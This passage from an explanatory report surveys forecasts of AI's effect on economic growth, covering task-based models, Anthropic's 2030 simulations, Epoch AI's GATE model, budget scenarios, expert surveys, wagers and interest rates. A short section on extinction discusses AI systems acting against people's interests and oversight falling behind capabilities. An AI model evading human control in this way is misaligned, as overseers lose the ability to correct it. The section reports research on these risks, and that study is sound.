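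AI Frontiers attributes part of the disagreement among economists to their views of difficult tasks. Acemoglu separates easy tasks from hard ones, while Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous range and expects AI to gradually move up to harder tasks. If Acemoglu is right, growth could stay near the modest boost for a long time. On Korinek's view, growth could eventually take off, but it would pass through intermediate rates first.

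The article illustrates a takeoff with growth of 2 percent in the first year, 8 percent in the fifth and 25 percent in the tenth. If the growth rate rises smoothly between those points, the economy is about 2.7 times as large after ten years, equivalent to constant growth of about 10 percent a year. Growth in the tenth year alone would look like a takeoff well under way, but the average for the decade would fall between the two clusters.

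Running more copies of an AI system does not necessarily make up for abilities it lacks. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. If that is implausible, AI companies cannot automate the last human research tasks just by running more copies of a system that is bad at them.

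Gradual automation could still be fast. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. This is one company's measurement of its own work, which is mostly digital. Nursing and construction are unlikely to change at that speed, so intermediate growth is more plausible for GDP than for AI software.

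### Extinction is a separate question

The worst outcome in the Dallas Fed's chart, human extinction, does not correspond to any value of r or of the elasticity of substitution. Those parameters affect how fast AI and the economy grow, but not whether AI systems act against people's interests or whether people can stop them.

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to find and fix problems, and that losing control of AI could, in the extreme case, lead to extinction. They also mention that AI might speed up safety research.

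But slower growth is not necessarily safe. Ord points out that AI progress at a steady ten times its present speed would bring many of the same dangers as accelerating progress. Li and colleagues construct an example in which AI companies divert increasing research effort to overseeing their systems. This prevents an explosion, but oversight still falls further behind AI's capabilities because the effort spent on it has steeply diminishing returns. They caution that the example rests on a simple measure of oversight and does not prove anything about real AI systems.

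A forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability of extinction separately for each growth path. The risk would barely show in a GDP forecast averaged across outcomes, because a 1 percent chance of extinction lowers expected GDP by only 1 percent, or about half a year of ordinary growth.

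## Simulated economies to 2030 and beyond

How fast machines take over human tasks largely determines whether growth stays near its old trend, takes off or ends up in between. Some economists now assume a particular speed and use a model of the whole economy to calculate the effects on output, wages and jobs. Their results differ enormously, in part because they make different assumptions about that speed and about how the economy responds.

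### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the US economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI, and one of the model's starting values comes from records of how people use Claude. But the economists who commented on a draft included Acemoglu and Moll, who both doubt that a takeoff is near. Anthropic's interactive version of the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists several of the reviewers' unresolved criticisms and states that the reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions.

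In the model, each task consists of many separate pieces of work. AI might review some contracts, for example, while people review the rest. Four inputs describe AI:

- the affected share, meaning how much of all work (weighted by pay) consists of tasks AI can do or help with
- diffusion, meaning how much of that work people actually use AI for
- the productivity gain on each piece of work done with AI
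- the automated share, meaning how much of the AI use replaces a worker instead of helping one

A further input sets how many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 35–57%, depending on the scenario | 35% | 57% | 123% |
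| Automated share | same as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | same as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The affected share for 2026 comes from the Claude records. For diffusion, Korinek and colleagues started from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI, then chose a lower number because those firms use it for only a few tasks. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

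Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that AI does or helps with, which is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by 2030. All of this work is in "cognitive" occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
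| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

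Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compares the first scenario to the arrival of the internet and the second to the internet and electricity arriving at once. The third has no precedent. Even the substantial scenario ends with growth above the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

The growth rates are for the last year of the simulation only. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or about 10 percent a year on average.

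Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say the scenarios are not predictions. The substantial scenario is in the middle because of the inputs they chose, so its position is no reason to think it is the most likely. Running the model with the typical answers from a survey of US adults gives similar results. The three paths stay close together until after 2027, and the researchers think current data cannot rule out any of them. According to Anthropic, some of their reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understates what is already visible in the data.

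### Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs

The TFP gain in each scenario comes almost entirely from the formula that Acemoglu used:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × affected share × diffusion × gain per piece of work

With the gains expressed as logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), the three scenarios work out as follows:

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.7 percent
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2 percent
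- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 14.4 percent

The full model gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The short formula overshoots in the extreme scenario because it leaves out Baumol's cost disease, which reduces the effect of further savings on work that is already cheap.

The gain in the modest scenario is very close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent. The main difference is that he expected it to take ten years, while the scenario reaches it by 2030.

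Moderate differences in the inputs multiply, as in Aghion and Bunel's recalculation. The short formula gives a gain 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, although no input is more than three times as large. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects AI to become extremely capable but to spread through the economy more slowly (Michigan Public, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026). One way to represent this view is to combine the extreme scenario's affected share and productivity gain with the modest scenario's diffusion. TFP then rises by about 4 percent, less than a third of the gain in the extreme scenario.

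### The investment behind 15 percent growth

GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms also add capital, such as chips and data centres. In the substantial scenario, higher TFP directly accounts for about 3 percentage points of the 8.3 percent gain, and extra capital accounts for more than 5. Higher unemployment reduces the gain by about half a point. Capital also accounts for more than half of the gain in the extreme scenario.

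How much capital firms add depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock increases when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it to 3 and test other values:

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 32.4% | +9.7% |
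| 6 | 9.1% | 37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | +30.1% |

If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and workers receive less of the gain. With an elasticity of 1, the average wage in the extreme scenario is lower than it would be without AI, even though the economy is a fifth larger.

The extreme scenario requires additional investment of more than half of GDP every year for three and a half years, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter of GDP. Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so making it 56 percent larger takes roughly two additional years' worth of GDP. Even the substantial scenario requires additional investment of about 14 percent of GDP a year.

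Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that an elasticity of 3 implies more capital than the country would save in five years at historical rates. They defend it by noting that investors around the world can finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two. This makes a larger investment boom plausible, but probably not one large enough for 15 percent growth. The test with an elasticity of 1 doesn't remove the problem, because the capital stock still becomes 33.5 percent larger in the extreme scenario.

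### Why unemployment is harder to simulate

Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, because workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is a third larger. The pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, and other workers gain nearly as much as those occupations lose. Capital income is 81 percent higher.

Unemployment depends mainly on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive workers' wages move halfway each year toward the level at which all of them could find work. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. Economists don't agree on this speed, so the 17.9 percent unemployment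 rate in the main results is much less certain than it looks. The speed matters less for GDP, which ends up 29 to 37 percent above the no-AI path.

The model also leaves out what happens when people who lose their jobs stop spending. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that it calculates GDP purely from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. This hardly matters in the modest scenario, but in the extreme one, where unemployment exceeds its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, weak demand could remove a significant part of the growth unless the government or the owners of capital spent more.

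### A model without a singularity

Korinek and colleagues include research in the model, but it adds very little. Research spending as a share of GDP follows the same path with or without AI, so AI raises research effort only as much as it raises GDP. In the extreme scenario, research effort in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. They set the returns ratio r to 0.35, so this increase would eventually raise the level of technology by about 10 percent. That takes decades, and the gain by 2030 is only 0.6 percent.

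An increase of one third is tiny compared with the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues expect once AI matches human experts. The increase is small because research in the Anthropic model uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, including physical work that AI can't do.

New ideas also have no effect on AI in the model. The researchers set the paths of the affected share, diffusion and the gain per piece of work in advance. Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. But the model represents self-improvement only as larger inputs, so the simulation cannot show whether it would happen.

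For these reasons, the model cannot produce a singularity, however large the inputs. AI can at most take over all cognitive work, which is about 37 percent of the economy once capital's share is included. Even if that work became free, the elasticity of 0.5 between tasks would limit the TFP gain to a factor of about 2.6, apart from the small contribution of research. Growth of 15 percent in 2030 is therefore the fastest part of a large one-time rise in the level of output, and growth would slow again as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over.

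This was a deliberate choice. Korinek and Jones have both co-written papers in which research by machines leads to a singularity. They and their colleagues say their estimate for research is probably a lower bound. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason the simulation stops in 2030.

### A loop from output back to AI

In Epoch AI's *GATE*, which simulates the world economy, AI progress depends on how much the economy invests in it. The model works as a loop:

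1. The economy spends part of its output on chips, data centres, and research into better hardware and software. This determines its "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.
2. Training AI systems with more effective compute increases the share of tasks they can do. Running them with more effective compute increases the number of digital workers available for those tasks.
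3. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output together.
4. Higher output pays for more chips and research.

In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest. In the standard version, this planner knows the future and wants people to consume as much as possible over time, with later consumption counting for less. Rapidly expanding production raises its cost, which limits how fast investment can grow. The model also allows for limits on energy and hardware efficiency.

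Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, meaning more than 30 percent a year, requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected the tasks left to humans to hold growth back more.

The CES formula explains how this is possible. The standard setting in *GATE* corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61 between tasks. At that elasticity, making 30 percent of tasks free raises the combined output of people and AI about 2.5-fold, as long as displaced workers move to other tasks. If this takes five years and ordinary capital keeps up, the economy grows about 20 percent a year, but if it takes 20 years, growth averages less than 5 percent. The finding that 30 percent automation is enough for 20 percent growth therefore depends on very fast automation, which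 depends on the planner's enormous investments.

### Where GATE goes wrong, in both directions

In the standard simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with commitments like the $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would justify a large upfront expense. The simulated economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely in reality.

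They therefore added three obstacles that users can switch on:

- AI developers receive only part of the benefits of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors give a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks.

With all three obstacles, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Growth becomes explosive around when AI can do all tasks. The third obstacle is harsher than anything likely to happen, so this is fairly good evidence that the result does not depend on workers changing jobs easily.

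But the obstacles do much less to bring the model's investment closer to real levels. The first two together reduce it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than companies invested in 2025. Potlogea and Ho mention possible reasons for the difference, such as fear of future regulation and uncertainty about robots, but do not know which matters most. They suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI. Investors may instead have good reasons to expect lower returns, in which case automation would also be slower than in the model.

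Sceptics object that *GATE* assumes firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. It also assumes that more computing power will eventually automate physical work, without modelling the robots separately. And because a planner makes all the decisions, no company in the model can keep prices high by limiting the supply of digital workers.

Some AI researchers instead find *GATE* too cautious. It omits productivity growth from sources other than AI and does not allow software to improve explosively while the rest of the economy grows at an ordinary pace. Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence, and they reject near-certainty that explosive growth will or won't happen. Criticism from both sides does little to show that the model is accurate, however, since errors in opposite directions may differ in size. *GATE* can help readers understand how rapid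 automation would affect growth, but its dates deserve little weight.

### Scenarios for the federal budget

Economists who study government budgets usually consider much slower changes. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, adds four AI scenarios to the 30-year projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. The CBO already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to business-sector TFP growth over the next decade, and the scenarios are in addition to that.

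| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Reduction in number of workers | GDP gain after 10 years | GDP gain after 30 years | Change in federal debt after 30 years (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise equally | 0.5 points | none | 5% | 16% | −39 points |
| Only the richest fifth gain | 0.5 points | none | 5% | 16% | −49 points |
| As above, with job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | 5% | 16% | −49 points |
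| Only capital owners in the richest fifth gain | 1 point | 6% | 9% | 35% | −49 points |

Without these effects, the CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In the first scenario, faster growth would prevent about half of this increase. Most of the improvement comes from GDP growing faster than government spending. For instance, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may not happen, since politicians have usually let many kinds of spending grow along with the economy.

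Who receives the gains can matter as much for the federal budget as how large they are. The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but reduces debt by the same amount, because the government taxes capital income less than wages. If the additional income went to both workers and capital owners in the richest fifth, debt would be 94 points lower.

Dynan and colleagues also attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they chose the growth rates instead of deriving them from what AI can do. Their results show what a given amount of growth would mean for the budget, but are not evidence that it will occur. None of their scenarios has AI barely affecting productivity or causing anything like a takeoff. Even in the most dramatic one, GDP takes 30 years to grow about as much as it does by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

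### The assumptions that separate the models

| | Korinek and colleagues | *GATE* | Dynan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines AI progress | Paths chosen in advance | Investment in computing and research | No explicit model of AI |
| Does higher output speed up AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Which work AI can take over | Cognitive work only | Eventually all work | Not specified |
| Delay before firms use AI | Included through diffusion | Not included | Only implicit in the growth rate |
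| Fastest growth | 15.4% in the year to 2030 | More than 30% a year | About 1 point a year above the CBO's baseline |

The first two models can be compared more closely because each has a case in which AI's share of tasks is 30 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does or helps with 30 percent of the work that people did before. It is capable of 50 percent, but people use it for only three fifths of that. In *GATE*, AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and the economy benefits immediately.

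The models also differ in how much AI lowers the cost of the tasks it takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI makes the work a little more than twice as productive, which raises TFP by 13.4 percent. If the same work became free, TFP would rise by about 49 percent. *GATE* is closer to the second case, because the economy can keep adding digital workers to the tasks they can do. Forecasters who agree on how much work AI will do can therefore disagree about growth if one expects AI to halve the cost of that work and another expects it to be almost free.

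Before 2030, the missing feedback in the Anthropic model may not matter much, because a user who expects AI to improve itself can choose larger inputs. That is not enough for later decades, because whether growth slows after AI has taken over cognitive work depends on whether the extra output funds robots and research that let machines do the remaining work.

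## What surveys, wagers and interest rates say

Someone has to choose the inputs of every simulation, and well-informed people choose very different ones. Surveys show how far apart their expectations are, while wagers and interest rates show what people will stake on them. All three reflect beliefs about AI's effect on growth, which may be wrong, and none measures that effect directly.

### What economists and AI experts expect

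For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete on average. About 3 percent of the invited experts finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to account for this, and the results changed little.

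Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
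- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It completes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI, so respondents had to judge that for themselves.

They then forecast average annual GDP growth over two five-year periods, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. The table shows each group's median forecasts.

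| Group | Average chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid | Growth, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. Their overall growth forecast is 2.5 percent, while eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The economists' median growth forecast for the first period is 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow and 2.6 percent if it is moderate, so they expect something close to the modest boost.

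They are much less sure about the rapid scenario. For 2045–2049, the median economist gives a 10 percent chance that growth will be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it will be above 7 percent. The AI experts' range is 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Both ranges are far below the 30 percent that would count as explosive growth.

A summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons for expecting so little change. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration could offset some of the gains. Several economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough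 to outweigh these obstacles.

### Disagreement about effects more than about AI

Karger and colleagues also investigated why individual forecasts differ. They divided the total spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into parts:

- about 84 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty
- 16 percent comes from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario
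- 0.3 percent comes from disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is

Economists in the survey disagree with one another far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. The same is true within each of the other groups, and the differences between groups are small.

The result is less surprising given that the median economist thinks rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 20 percent or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7 percent or less. If the effect is one point, that gap changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. For people who think rapid progress would bring growth of 20 percent, it would change expected growth by more than two points. The survey included few people with such views, so it can't show why they disagree with economists.

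Some of the disagreement about economic effects may also be disagreement about AI itself, since two people who both imagine rapid progress could have quite different machines in mind. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because respondents who departed from the survey's descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

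They are more concerned that the survey may have anchored respondents by displaying past growth prominently next to the questions, so that they started from the historical figure and adjusted it too little. One sign of this is that a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 considered rapid AI progress more likely but gave almost the same economic forecasts.

The growth models give another reason to suspect anchoring. In the simple CES economy with an elasticity of 0.3, output grows 3.5 percent a year if machines take over about 2.4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. People's share of tasks would then halve every 29 years, which is very slow if machines can already do most tasks in 2030 for no more than a person costs. The economists' forecast for the 2040s therefore requires something to slow automation this much. Adoption could be that slow, or people could insist on human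 workers for much of the economy. The forecast for the years before 2030 is easier to defend, because firms would have had little time to adopt the new systems.

### What the American public expects

The survey of US adults that Korinek and colleagues used in their simulations took a different approach. Between 11 and 23 August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 people about AI itself. The questions covered:

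- when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional
- how much of the work AI can do people will actually use it for
- how much time it will save
- whether it will work alone or alongside a person
- how long someone who loses a job to AI will need to find one in a new occupation

Korinek and colleagues fed the answers into their model to calculate the economic outcome for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions, so respondents didn't have to forecast GDP themselves. In the median result, GDP at the start of 2030 is 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the 8.3 percent in their substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent.

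Opinions about AI's abilities vary just as much. About 39 percent of adults expect AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent say it never will. On tasks that suit AI, about 30 percent expect it to save no time, and 49 percent expect it to cut the time by at least half.

The public looks much more optimistic in this survey than in the one by Karger and colleagues. A gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, spread over five years and added to ordinary growth of 2 percent, comes to about 3.7 percent a year. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.4 percent.

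The later survey followed several more months of AI progress, but the method probably explains more of the gap. Few people would multiply AI's abilities, use and time savings together in their heads. A person who has to name a growth rate, with a chart of past growth on the screen, can pick a number near the recent average. The 8.6 percent figure has weaknesses too. It combines the public's beliefs about AI with the model's assumptions about how the economy works, including a large supply of new capital, and it leaves out the 70 percent of respondents who skipped a question or were unsure about one.

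### The two camps in Cunningham's collection

Published forecasts are much further apart than the survey medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects 14 of them. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, and the highest is *GATE*'s, at 30 points. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a related chart in which Cunningham divides forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect less than 3 percent a year, and the insiders expect far more.

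Cunningham attributes the gap mainly to different expectations about how fast AI will improve. By this account, many economists get small numbers because they model AI as a one-time shock, calculating what the economy gains from a fixed set of abilities without accounting for further improvement.

His summaries cover the assumptions behind 12 of the 14 forecasts, and nine of those 12 treat AI as a single wave of improvement. An International Monetary Fund study of Europe, for example, reuses Acemoglu's formula and estimates a boost of 0.2 percentage points a year. It looks only five years ahead because the formula leaves out long-term transformation. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes AI's labour savings will rise from 25 to 40 percent over several decades. But its projected boost peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades, leaving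 GDP 3.7 percent higher in 2075.

The other three forecasts assume continuing progress and are the highest in the collection. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expect a one-time gain of 18 percent over ten years, plus a growth rate that stays one percentage point higher because AI also speeds up innovation. Output then nearly doubles in 20 years. Korinek and Suh assume that AI takes over every task within 20 years and project growth of about 18 percent a year. In *GATE*, AI improves as the world invests more in it.

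The explanation therefore works well for published models, though the economists who built them did not necessarily believe that AI would stop improving. Some chose a short horizon or a fixed set of abilities because it was easier to measure. A model can also predict faster growth than its builders expect. *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

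Cunningham's explanation fits the economists in the survey less well. Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid progress in AI, and the median forecast still rose only to 3.3 percent. Coey's explanation, that economists see bottlenecks as serious limits on growth, fits those answers better. But Cunningham could still be partly right, because the scenario described AI's abilities only as of 2030. An economist who imagined that they would then stop improving would again be forecasting a one-time shock.

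### Why arguing has not brought them together

In a 2022 experiment described in Asterisk Magazine, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. It asked them, among other things, how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially gave this a 5 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent.

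The participants then read each other's arguments. The organisers rewarded clear explanations and accurate predictions of the other group's answers, so everyone had a reason to understand the opposing side. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their forecast to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' forecast was still 25 percent.

The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

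The essayist, who doubts that explosive growth is coming, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. For example, Jones and Tonetti's growth-model simulations can produce either an explosion or business as usual, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet check, so they give neither side much reason to change its mind. People then rely on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience mostly unrelated to AI.

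This seems right about the models. By Bayes' rule, evidence that moves a person from 2.5 to 25 percent would have to be about 13 times as likely in a world heading for such growth as in a world that is not. An argument about the right value of an elasticity can hardly be that strong. But some starting beliefs may still be more reasonable than others, even if arguments fail to change them. Two centuries of steady growth support the sceptics' starting point, while the much longer record of accelerating growth gives some support to the other side.

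### Betting on growth

In August 2026, Benjamin Moll, who with Imas had made the case against double-digit growth, put money on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if inflation-adjusted US GDP per capita grows by at least 15 percent within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that it will.

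The rules measure growth from the highest level reached at any point up to a year earlier, so a rebound after a deep recession would not count. Only human beings count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues would narrowly meet the condition around the start of 2030.

Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from MacAskill's side. At these four-to-one odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The bet shows only that his side puts the chance above 20 percent and that Moll and Ho put it below. Their actual estimates could be 21 and 19 percent, or 60 and 1.

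Even the break-even figure is uncertain, because a dollar is worth less to people who have become much richer. If a boom made each dollar a third less valuable, both sides would break even when the probability of a boom was about 27 percent. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might find the money more useful in a boom. A bet like this also cannot reflect the risk of extinction, since no one would be left to collect.

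*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager, in which Matthew Barnett, a co-author of *GATE*, bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043. The post's writer expects to lose a different AI bet to Barnett but still wants to bet against him on growth. Like the economists surveyed, the writer expects fast progress in AI but has doubts about its economic effects.

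### What interest rates should reveal

Bond markets involve far more money than private bets. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, because the money will matter less to them then, or if they expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. A widely expected takeoff or catastrophe should therefore raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

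Economists express this with the Ramsey formula, here with an added term for the risk of extinction:

real interest rate = ρ + m + θ × g

Here ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting, and m is the yearly probability that everyone dies. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ (theta) measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer.

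Suppose that ρ is 1 percent, θ is one, and nobody expects extinction. With consumption growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone became certain that consumption would grow by 10 percent a year, the rate would rise to 11 percent. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year would add one percentage point. A modest boost to growth of 0.3 points would raise the rate by 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from its ordinary movements.

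There was no sign of an 11 percent world in 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes AI as "moderately heating up" the economy. The five largest investors in data centres are on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year by 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024. This demand for funds would push real rates up by itself, but housing investment has weakened, and total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, finds this puzzling because a country with such a promising opportunity should be investing more overall.

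### Why calm rates prove little

Many things besides AI affect interest rates. In mid-2026, nominal rates were high mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation, as the Minneapolis Fed explains. Government borrowing tends to raise real rates, and an ageing population that saves for retirement tends to lower them. When rates rise or fall by a percentage point, economists therefore cannot easily tell how much of the change comes from beliefs about AI.

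The formula also uses the growth rate of consumption, not GDP. Cristina Arellano, another economist at the bank, notes that the technology sector produces about 15 percent of US output but accounts for only 7 percent of consumption. Growth concentrated in that sector therefore raises rates less. Rates also depend on how the gains are distributed. Office workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, even if they expect the economy to boom, and their saving would push rates down.

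Rates also respond weakly to a boom that is possible but unlikely. The earlier forecaster saw a 90 percent chance of 2.2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 15 percent growth. If all investors held this view of consumption over the next ten years, and θ were one, the ten-year real rate would be only about 0.7 points higher than if they were certain of 2.2 percent growth. A safe bond pays the same in both futures, but its payment is worth little to people who have become four times as rich, so the possibility of a boom hardly affects what investors will pay for the bond today. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against a widespread, confident belief that a takeoff is near, but not against a belief that it has a one in ten chance.

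Investors may also be wrong. They read the same forecasts as everyone else, and if most of them share the economists' expectation of 2.5 percent growth, bond prices only reflect that opinion and add no evidence for it. Someone sure of a takeoff could try to profit by borrowing at today's long-term rates and repaying out of a much larger income. But lenders limit how much a person can borrow against future wealth, and a borrower who expected the boom ten years too early could go bankrupt before it came.

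## Effects of AI observed so far

By late 2026, economists could measure some of AI's effects, especially in software development, where programmers adopted it early. The gains are large for single tasks such as writing code but smaller when measured by finished products, and economists still disagree about whether any of them are visible in national statistics.

### A company that set out to double its output

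In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

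AI did not cause all of this increase. Other things changed at the company during those months, and the developers who took up AI early were already more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

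The main estimate is that AI had raised developers' output by 46 percent from its earlier level by April 2026. Developers gained only about 12 percent when they started using AI, and the rest of the increase came as they used it more.

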